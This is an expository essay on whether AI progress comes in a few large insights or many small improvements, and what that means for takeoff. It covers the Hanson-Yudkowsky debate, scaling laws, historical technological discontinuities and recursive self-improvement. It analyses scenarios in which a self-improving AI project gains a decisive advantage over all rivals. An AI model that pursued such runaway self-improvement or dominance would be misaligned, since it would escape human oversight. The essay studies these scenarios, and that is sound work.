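# Few large insights or many small improvements: how AI advances and what that implies for takeoff

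## The question and the terms it needs

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how sudden it will be, largely because they disagree about how AI research advances. A team that finds a powerful new idea for building AI might leap ahead of the rest of the world and stay there, or it might gain a few months before its rivals copy the idea or find a substitute. Which outcome is more likely depends on how much a single idea can improve AI, and on how much of AI's progress comes from big ideas rather than thousands of small fixes and refinements.

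Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, explained in a March 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias why the answer matters. He expects rapid change all over the world at once when AI can replace nearly all human workers. The main reason he could see for expecting it in one place instead was that AI progress might arrive in unusually few, unusually large packages, so a team that found a large one could jump far ahead. The world would then have one main AI system rather than many with similar levels of ability.

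Safety work would differ between those two worlds. A design that keeps a system's values from drifting might protect everybody if there is one main system. If there are many, one laboratory's careful design doesn't change the other laboratories' systems, and holding all of them in check would take strong global governance, which Hanson thought would be hard to achieve. He inferred from the field's focus on single systems that its researchers expected only one. That inference is a little hasty, since a reliable way to keep one system's values fixed would be useful to any developer who adopted it. Still, someone who expects many systems has more reason to work on treaties and inspection, and someone who expects one has reason to care a great deal about who builds it.

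The answer also affects when to work on AI risk. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson told the research group AI Impacts that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. Waiting is reasonable advice if leads stay small, but much worse advice if one discovery can decide the outcome within weeks.

### The 2008 debate and its vocabulary

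The dispute in its present form goes back to 2008, when Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson dates the exchange from June to December of that year, and most of the posts are from November and December. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky then debated live at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital, which LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates to June 2011. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued that they would. The audience favoured him by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.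 In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson concluded very little from this because he thinks contrarians usually win debates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the posts and a transcript of the live debate as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

After the live event, Hanson reduced the dispute to one question: "how chunky and powerful" are the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general? He more often uses the word "lumpy" for chunky. Progress is lumpy when most of the total gain comes from a few advances, and granular when most of it comes from many small ones.

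Suppose a field's methods become 1,000 times more efficient over a decade. Progress is lumpy if two discoveries brought a factor of 20 each, since together they account for a factor of 400 and everything else adds only a factor of 2.5. It is granular if the same gain came from about 72 compounding improvements of 10% each. Real fields fall somewhere between, and Hanson's usage leaves the boundary vague. The wiki entry *Lumpiness*, which collects examples of the word, notes that it is unclear whether a distribution needs a thick tail to count as lumpy or whether any unevenness will do. It therefore helps to ask what share of the gain came from the largest few advances, and to treat "lumpy" and "granular" as the ends of a scale.

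Hanson had already connected lumps with competition in a November 2008 post. He listed the factors that determine how far the best of several competing firms pulls ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", because the more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more it varies between firms. Another was information leaks, which narrow the gap because rivals copy the leader. Yudkowsky objected to the post's title and thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been clearer.

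A local takeoff is one in which a single project pulls far ahead of everyone else, even if that takes ten years. Foom is the informal name for a very fast local takeoff, centred on one AI system or team. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined.

Hanson's opening post in the book illustrates how these might fit together with an imagined company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve its tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and stays closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. UberTool would have had a local takeoff, but it is less clear whether it would also have a decisive advantage, since a firm can undercut every competitor and still have to obey a government with an army. Hanson used the story to ask what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance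 of success.

### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence now comes from large language models, which were developed after the 2008 debate. These programs take text and assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

The underlying system is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. These strengths are the network's weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them. The network's architecture determines what kinds of units it has and how they connect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, most leading general-purpose models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network draw more heavily on the parts of the input most relevant to the token it is processing.

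Besides an architecture, a developer needs data and compute. The data is text from across the internet, along with images, audio and other material. Teams put a lot of labour into filtering out harmful or useless content, removing duplicates and balancing the topics. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The largest training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

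Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but is not yet a good assistant.

Post-training makes the base model's behaviour more useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the main way to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers who are behind can catch up faster through distillation,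 which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation needs a stronger model, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can speed the spread of abilities, even from models whose weights are secret.

An insight can enter at any of these points. A researcher might find a better architecture, a better filter for the data, a more efficient way of adjusting the weights or a better source of reward, and the process doesn't determine in advance whether the gain will be 2% or a factor of ten. People in the field also disagree about where the finished model's capabilities come from. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body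 of data. Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), sees pretraining as supplying the knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it.

### Loss and scaling laws

To compare advances, researchers need a number for how good a model is. For pretraining, that number is usually loss, which Raschka explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The model's overall loss is the average over every token in a large body of text that it did not train on. A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 1.39 if one quarter, and 0 if the model was certain of it, so lower is better.

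A scaling law is a fitted curve that shows how loss falls as training compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Provided that data was plentiful and each model was the right size for its budget, one formula described the results over about eight orders of magnitude of compute:

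L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The exponent, 0.05, sets how steeply the loss falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. A model with a loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.67 to a choice among 14 or 15. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

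Later versions of the formula add a floor, a loss that the curve approaches but never goes below. The exponent then applies only to the loss above the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the law in this form. It warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes, so it treats the law as a local empirical model, with no guarantee that the line continues.

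The scaling law gives the improvement a developer can expect from spending more with no new ideas. This is the baseline for measuring an insight's contribution, which is whatever improvement it adds beyond that. Because the exponent is so small, a modest reduction in loss can match the effect of a large increase in compute. On the 2020 curve, a trick that cuts the loss by 11% at a fixed budget is equivalent to using ten times the compute. Compute-equivalent gain expresses improvements in this way, as the number of times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Many design choices produce almost no gain on this measure. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth in their networks by a factor of 40 at constant size, and the loss barely changed.

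A serious limitation of pretraining loss as a measure is that it leaves out what reinforcement learning contributes, as Jared Kaplan, the lead author in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That contribution can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference was due to reinforcement learning.

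OpenAI's own record, which Pachocki published in November 2026, shows how hard it is to identify lumps from a curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

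The chart plots loss against date, so the bend could equally come from a single large discovery, many small improvements arriving together, or a jump in spending. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training FLOPs, which would at least separate the effect of spending from that of ideas. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

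### Four positions

Yudkowsky expects a few deep insights into how intelligence works, which one team could find and turn into a foom. Hanson, and later the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, expect many small improvements spread across the field, with nobody far ahead for long. A third camp thinks present methods will not reach general AI (AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work), so at least one large insight is still missing. The last camp agrees that improvements are mostly small but doubts they will stay spread out, because once AI systems do the research, a single developer could accumulate them faster than all its rivals.

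This last idea predates the AI systems that have made it pressing. A reader commented under Hanson's 2011 post that even if insights are not chunky, the first machine researcher to surpass the best human might produce ten or a hundred times as many each week. By July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham were writing in METR's *Notes* about an economic model of the same loop and whether its feedback could be strong enough to keep research accelerating without further help.

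## Lumpiness, continuity, speed and concentration are separate questions

Someone who expects one team to pull far ahead in AI usually also expects a few big ideas, a sudden jump and very rapid improvement. Any of these four claims can be true without the others.

Lumpiness is the share of the total gain that comes from the few largest advances. Progress is continuous if measured capability stays close to its past trend, and discontinuous if it jumps well above it. Speed is the gain per year. Concentration is high when one developer can use most of the gain and the others can't. A chart of the best system's performance over time shows speed and continuity. Showing lumpiness also requires a record of what caused each rise, and showing concentration requires a separate line for each developer.

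The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" and "fast" confuse how smooth a takeoff is with how soon it comes, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth takeoff can come sooner than a sharp one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that if AI speeds up research well before it reaches human level, it will reach that level earlier than if all the acceleration came at the end.

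Whether progress is continuous also depends on what it is measured against. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort, but does not assume this about calendar time. If AI systems took over the research, effort could rise so steeply that progress would appear as a jump when plotted by year, even if it were smooth relative to effort.

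### Two fields with the same growth

Suppose two fields each improve by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, an average of one doubling a year. In the even field, 100 equal improvements of 7.2% arrive at a steady pace. In the lumpy field, 98 improvements of 1.4% also arrive at a steady pace, but together they produce only a fourfold gain. The rest comes from two discoveries, one at the end of year three and one at the end of year seven, each a 16-fold gain.

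Improvements multiply, so shares are easiest to count in doublings, and each field has ten. The two largest advances supply 0.2 doublings in the even field and eight in the lumpy one. The last column of the table shows the lumpy field with only one change, which is that each discovery spreads at a steady rate over three years.

| | Even field | Lumpy field | Lumpy field, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
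| Total gain in ten years | 1,024× | 1,024× | 1,024× |
| Share from the top two advances | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Largest single jump | 1.07× | 16× | 1.01× |
| Gain in the fastest year | 2× | 18× | 2.9× |

Slow adoption removes the jumps but doesn't make the underlying advances any less lumpy. The chart shows only a change in slope, from 15% a year to 2.9-fold a year and then back to 15%.

Whether a 16-fold jump counts as a discontinuity depends on the rate of progress before it. The lumpy field doubled every five years until its first discovery, so that discovery's four doublings equal 20 years of progress at the earlier rate. By the end of year seven, the field has averaged 0.77 doublings a year since the start, including the first discovery. At that rate, the equally large second discovery equals only about five years of progress.

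### Historical cases that separate them

The printing press was a large idea, but its effect on book production looks fairly smooth in the surviving figures. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a study of historical technologies, estimates that book production in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and began doubling every 43 years shortly after the press appeared. That raised growth over a century from about twofold to about fivefold. Production also jumped at about the time of the press, but not by much more than it did in nearby centuries. The data points are 50 or 100 years apart, so a sudden change within a decade would not be visible.

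Some causes of delay are specific to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some algorithmic innovations have more effect in large training runs than in small experiments, which makes them hard to recognise early. Developers must also fit a new method to their hardware and existing software.

The first nuclear bomb was the opposite case, in which many steps with no visible result led to a sudden jump. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) describes a programme with 130,000 workers at its peak. It pursued three methods of separating the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and also made plutonium in reactors. The simplest bomb design fired one piece of fissile material into another. This would not work for plutonium, so the scientists had to develop a way to compress it with explosives. None of these steps produced even a small nuclear explosion. An explosion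 required a critical mass, which is enough material packed closely enough for each splitting atom to set off others in a growing chain reaction. On 16 July 1945 the yield went from zero to about 21 kilotons of TNT, or 24.8 kilotons according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021).

The threshold doesn't explain the whole jump. Katja Grace, who co-wrote the AI Impacts study, gives two causes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015). Nuclear reactions release roughly 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between, and the need for a critical mass meant the first bomb couldn't be weak. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible and that the United States later built one with a yield of ten tons, but someone replied that even this was powerful for its weight. A month earlier, in *AI and the Big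 Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace had attributed the jump almost entirely to the energy gap. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, so even if explosive power had climbed steadily from then until the 1945 bombs, each year would have brought about as much progress as 1,000 years at the earlier rate.

Whether the bomb was a case of small steps is also debatable, since fission itself was a great discovery. Transatlantic flight is a clearer example. In Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), aeroplanes gain speed and range gradually from 1903, but this doesn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one can fly about 1,600 miles. In 1919 Alcock and Brown crossed at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

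Even the nuclear bomb looks like a smooth advance when measured by cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, excluding development, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The group suspects that value for money is generally steadier than technical performance. If crossing a threshold brings a large reward, people will spend heavily to cross it, which uses up much of the reward.

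Hanson forecasts rapid change all over the world at once, which would be fast but not concentrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the speed of capability gains and the speed of their adoption. Even modest improvements could transform an economy if everyone adopted them quickly.

The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, is a fair example of slow but concentrated progress. Improvement was modest after the first leap. AI Impacts cites a count of nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini. A commenter under *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post about the size of the American lead, puts the arsenal below 100 as late as 1948, with yields still around 20 kilotons.

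### How often technologies jump

The AI Impacts study examined how common discontinuities are in technology generally, as a starting point for judging AI. Its researchers collected historical data on measures such as bridge span and explosive power. For each measure, they fitted a trend to the data up to each point and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the next point was. If a measure that had been rising by two a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The study calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a jump "robust" if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

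They examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and there were 88 such jumps. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, including the bomb, the 1919 flight, the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

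That 14% probably overestimates how much technological progress comes in jumps, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain them. It could also underestimate lumpiness, since it leaves out big ideas whose benefits came gradually. Grace thought some of the data was unreliable but expected the broad picture to hold.

Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This fits an argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. When thousands of people work on a valuable goal, they divide it into many subproblems. If all of these must be solved together, a leap in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they can substitute for one another, their contributions add up, and single leaps partly average out. General AI ability is a very broad measure, so on this argument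 it should be among the smoother ones.

Grace also noticed that discontinuities tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

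Only two of the trends, chess ratings and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) concludes that no argument its researchers had seen made a large jump in AI more likely than the very low base rate for all technologies, though they consider the question open. They had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years when they wrote this. The 2020 results led Grace to think that discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

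Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress limits what this evidence can show about AI, because it makes jumps look large in slow fields and small in fast ones. Explosives had improved only about fourfold per kilogram in a thousand years, so the atomic bomb counted as a jump of about 7,000 years. In a field that doubles every year, a 100-year discontinuity would require a single improvement by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion. If AI improved at that rate, a sixteenfold jump would count as only four years of progress, yet it could put one laboratory well ahead of the rest.

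### From lumpy progress to a single winner

Other things being equal, lumpiness favours a single winner. Suppose two equally good laboratories work in each of the fields above, and chance decides which one makes each improvement. If neither copies the other, the leader in the even field will typically be ahead by a factor of about two after ten years. In the lumpy field, there is a 50% chance that one laboratory makes both discoveries, which puts it ahead by a factor of about 256. But if the other laboratory copies each discovery after a year, the lead peaks at a factor of about 16 and is gone a year later.

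So the inference from "progress is lumpy" to "one team pulls far ahead" needs more than its starting point:

1. A few advances account for most of the gain.
2. At least one of them pays off quickly, without years of adoption and scaling.
3. The team that finds it keeps the method secret.
4. Rivals need a long time to copy it, rediscover it or find a substitute.
5. The finder has enough compute, money and staff to use it at full size.

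Nuclear weapons show how unreliable secrecy can be, even when the payoff is sudden. The central insight did not stay secret. Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and by August 1939 Einstein was warning President Roosevelt about bombs, so the country where the discovery happened was not the one that benefited from it. The United States did hide the engineering, but one commenter under *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* says that Soviet spies stole much of it. Another thinks the thefts mattered less, because the important secret was that a bomb would work, and its use against Japan revealed that. An AI company that sells access to a new model has the same problem, since its customers and rivals learn that such a model is possible.

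The Soviet Union took about four years to copy the atomic bomb. The post tentatively argues that a four-year lead was enough for a decisive advantage and a two-year lead probably wasn't. Several commenters disagree, because the United States had few bombs and could deliver them only in slow aircraft. Their objection shows that an advantage takes time to become usable, and that this time should be compared with the time rivals take to catch up.

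How far ahead a leading laboratory is also depends on how fast the whole field improves. A laboratory with a three-month lead is 19% ahead if the field doubles each year, but 5.6 times ahead if it improves a thousandfold a year. AI Impacts suggests that a decisive advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere. Very fast growth looks like an exception, because it can turn an ordinary delay in copying into a large gap in ability even if every developer improves smoothly.

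Only countries with enough resources could use the discovery of fission to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project spent $2.2 billion, most of it long after the physics was common knowledge, and producing fissile material is still the main obstacle for a country that wants a bomb. Compute may similarly limit who can act on an insight in AI.

Only one of the five premises, lumpiness, concerns the size of single advances. A developer could also get far ahead through small improvements, if it made most of them and its rivals were slow to copy them.

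## Yudkowsky's case for a few deep insights

Yudkowsky thinks one project could pull far ahead because an insight into how thinking works can help its owner find the next insight. A rival might copy the first idea within a year, but by then the leader would have used it to find several more. He made this case in blog posts in late 2008 and in a technical report in 2013. It has four premises:

1. Thinking in general has an architecture, meaning a way of representing problems, learning and searching for answers, which is separate from what a mind knows about any particular subject.
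2. Nobody has yet discovered some important parts of this architecture.
3. An AI built around one of the missing parts would find the next ones faster.
4. The gains would compound inside the project that started, faster than others could copy them.

Here, "architecture" means more than the layout of a neural network. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes intelligence as the ability to find good solutions efficiently across many subjects. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. If one mechanism underlies this ability, improving it would help with everything at once, including AI research.

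Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example is calculus. By contrast, he imagines creatures that evolve an ability to add five to things, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and never acquire general addition because their special cases cover nearly everything they meet. A laboratory that gives its AI one skill at a time is in much the same position, and a competitor that found the equivalent of addition could suddenly overtake it. The parable illustrates what a deep insight would do, but it isn't evidence that there is one to find about intelligence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a later version of the claim that such an insight exists.

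Yudkowsky's 2013 report lists three ways a foom might start, only the first of which requires a new insight. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough that lets an AI redesign its own algorithms, a population of self-modifying programs might reach sustained improvement by chance, or someone might run existing methods on far more computing power than anyone had tried. Once the process is under way, though, Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to contribute more than faster hardware.

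### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The premise that each discovery speeds up the next is a claim about a quantity that Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its thinking to build a better AI, which can then put more thinking into building the next one. Let k be the number of further units that each unit of improvement makes possible. If the first improvement, counted as round one, is 10 units, the running total depends on k as follows.

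| | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| k = 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 99 |
| k = 1.1 | 61 | 159 | about 11,600 |

When k is below one, the improvements shrink toward zero. With k at 0.9, the total never passes 100. When k is above one, the total grows without limit until k falls. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 are not very different after five rounds, so an observer who saw only those rounds could easily mistake one for the other.

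Yudkowsky's example of self-improvement that fizzles is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to search for more speedups, then on a simple linear assumption the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. A more ambitious case was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It had rules for solving problems and rules for improving its rules, including the improvement rules themselves. It beat human players at a war game, but it eventually stopped finding ways to improve itself, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky attributed this to EURISKO changing its rules blindly or by simple recipes, without the kind of abstract understanding he calls insight.

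How long each round takes matters as much as k. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its k was 1.0006, so each neutron led to slightly more than one new neutron on average. The reaction took two minutes to double because it could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged after a delay. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Building a chip factory is slow, like waiting for the delayed neutrons, whereas an AI can rewrite software or rent more computers almost at once. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, constantly reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, so a self-improving AI would prefer it to one that returned 100-fold after a year.

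He sketches three futures that depend on k. If k is below one, even very clever machines do little to improve themselves, and life goes on mostly as before. If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up the growth of the world economy, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. If k is well above one and the rounds are short, the result is a foom.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had measured k. A commenter under *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out that Fermi had a physical theory precise enough to predict how his pile would behave, while Yudkowsky had no comparable model of intelligence. In place of such a model, Yudkowsky relies mainly on evidence from evolution. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors under steady outside pressure, with no sign that each step took ten times as long as the one before. If a mind were improving itself, the pressure would increase as the mind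 became more capable. He therefore expects a self-improving system either to get stuck or to break through into rapid growth, and considers anything in between unlikely.

The evolutionary record is evidence against a steep rise in difficulty over the range it covers, but it doesn't show that growth would be fast. If each unit of effort always produces the same gain in intelligence, and a mind's effort is proportional to its intelligence, then growth is exponential. The doubling time could still be an hour or a century, depending on the size of that gain. A forecast of weeks or days requires further evidence about AI research itself.

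### Why the gain would stay in one project

As Hanson reads the argument, the leading AI would have to find new insights faster than all the other research teams put together, even if those teams shared their results. Yudkowsky thinks this is less demanding than it seems because human research is so inefficient. Scientists sleep, spend decades learning what others already know, and communicate through speech and writing. He also thinks science speeds up very little when more people join it.

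One of his examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won in 62 moves. If the team could have copied skill from its best member to all the others, as AI systems might, it would presumably have done better. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the example. A bigger problem is that a leading AI project would be competing with other AI projects, whose systems could copy skills too. The inefficiency of human groups is a good reason to expect AI to overtake human researchers, but it doesn't give one AI project an edge over another.

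### Four of the six reasons from 2011

After the live debate in 2011, Hanson listed on Overcoming Bias six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights into the mind's architecture remain undiscovered, and answered each one. Hanson did not count the general advantages of computers over brains, such as speed and editable code, as relevant insights, because every AI team has them. Two of the six reasons concern chimpanzees, and the other four are easier to assess.

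People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that some general ability underlies them all. Hanson replied that this pattern has other possible causes. People with different talents may have children together, who then inherit those talents as a set. Skill at one task may help with another, or brains may vary in some overall chemical resource. None of these explanations requires clever people to have a component that others lack. His reply undermines most of the argument for hidden architecture, but small differences in brains can still produce large differences in achievement. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person they had met, didn't have a brain even twice the normal size.

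Human reasoning errors are better evidence. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and most fail the Wason selection task, a short puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds are far from the best possible design, although he says this is an impression from long acquaintance with the research and that no single study establishes it. Hanson answered that any mind must trade accuracy against speed and resources, that the errors may do little harm in ordinary decisions, and that cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable without any new architecture. His reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that there is a lot of room above human ability, and Hanson himself expects superintelligent machines. But we can't tell from the errors whether progress beyond human ability will take a few large steps or many small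 ones.

Yudkowsky also cited the invention of science, a general method that brought progress in many fields. Hanson thought people had probably tried similar things many times before, but that science works only with enough people, communication and activity. Science required no change to anyone's brain, so this is a good answer if the question is about brain architecture. But science might still be an insight in Yudkowsky's broader sense, since it made many kinds of problems easier to solve. Even then, it is an awkward precedent for him, because science advanced largely through people publishing their results for others to use.

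The last of the four reasons is that researchers who aim at artificial general intelligence concentrate on architecture and share little content, meaning stored knowledge about particular subjects. Hanson replied that these researchers were a small community, while the vast majority of AI researchers collected and applied small insights. Universities also discourage large projects that combine a lot of content, since small changes to a big system are hard to publish. This reason gives almost no support to Yudkowsky's case, because what a group chooses to work on is weak evidence about what will succeed.

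The history of AI software is more informative, but Yudkowsky's example from chess gives his case mixed support. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor, and Yudkowsky credits much of this progress to better algorithms. But he adds that progress was especially fast after programmers began to publish their code, which fits Hanson's picture of shared improvements at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky later found a more favourable example in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017.

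### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees deserves the most attention because humans are the one known case in which general intelligence rose far enough to transform the world. By Yudkowsky's figures, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genes, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. The human cortex has roughly four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon, so a modest redesign seems to have had an enormous practical effect.

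Yudkowsky thinks most of the change from ape to human brains was in their algorithms. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, human intelligence would probably have evolved much sooner. He also points to the brain's energy use, about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go to other parts of the body. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting when lamps become more efficient.

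Evolution also had limited room to redesign the brain. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000, spreading takes around 875 generations. A part that is useful only with another can't spread until the other is common, so complex machinery has to evolve in sequence. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, and the human brain still looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Yudkowsky argues that if improvements had become steadily less valuable, the later ones would hardly have spread. He also says that steeply diminishing returns would have let other species nearly catch up. Humans are the only species that builds rockets, whereas millions of species are poisonous.

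Yudkowsky concedes that one important uncertainty is how strongly selection acted on intelligence. It may have acted much more strongly as human ancestors came to rely on intelligence to survive. The gap would then reflect a lot of optimisation in a short time, and the return on each unit of optimisation could have been quite ordinary.

It is also unclear whether a few deep insights produced the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky attributes it to "a whole bag of design improvements". He guesses that modelling other individuals led to modelling oneself, which helped make language possible, and that language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit others. He compares this to falling up a flight of stairs, because each step made the next more likely. If he is right, the chimpanzee comparison is better evidence that improvements can lead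 to further improvements than that a few large ones account for most progress.

In Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes the gap to culture, saying the decisive human advantage was the ability to accumulate discoveries across generations. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, then large ones.

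A small calculation shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If the share is half, the total never exceeds two units. At 90% the limit is 10 units, and at 99% it is 100. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the limit by ten, though no individual has become more inventive. Someone who compared the two societies by their technology would greatly overestimate the difference between their brains.

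Yudkowsky discussed this explanation at length in 2013. If humans gained most of their advantage by crossing a threshold for sharing knowledge, an AI can't gain the same advantage by crossing it again. He gave two replies. First, humans may be barely over the threshold. People share ideas through slow speech, while AI systems could copy whole skills exactly, and better communication through the printing press brought large gains long after the invention of writing. He admitted that going from no sharing to a little might still be worth more than all the later steps together. Second, there are probably more thresholds to come. Humans can't rewrite their own brains or expand onto new hardware, and it would be surprising if such a young species had already crossed every threshold that matters.

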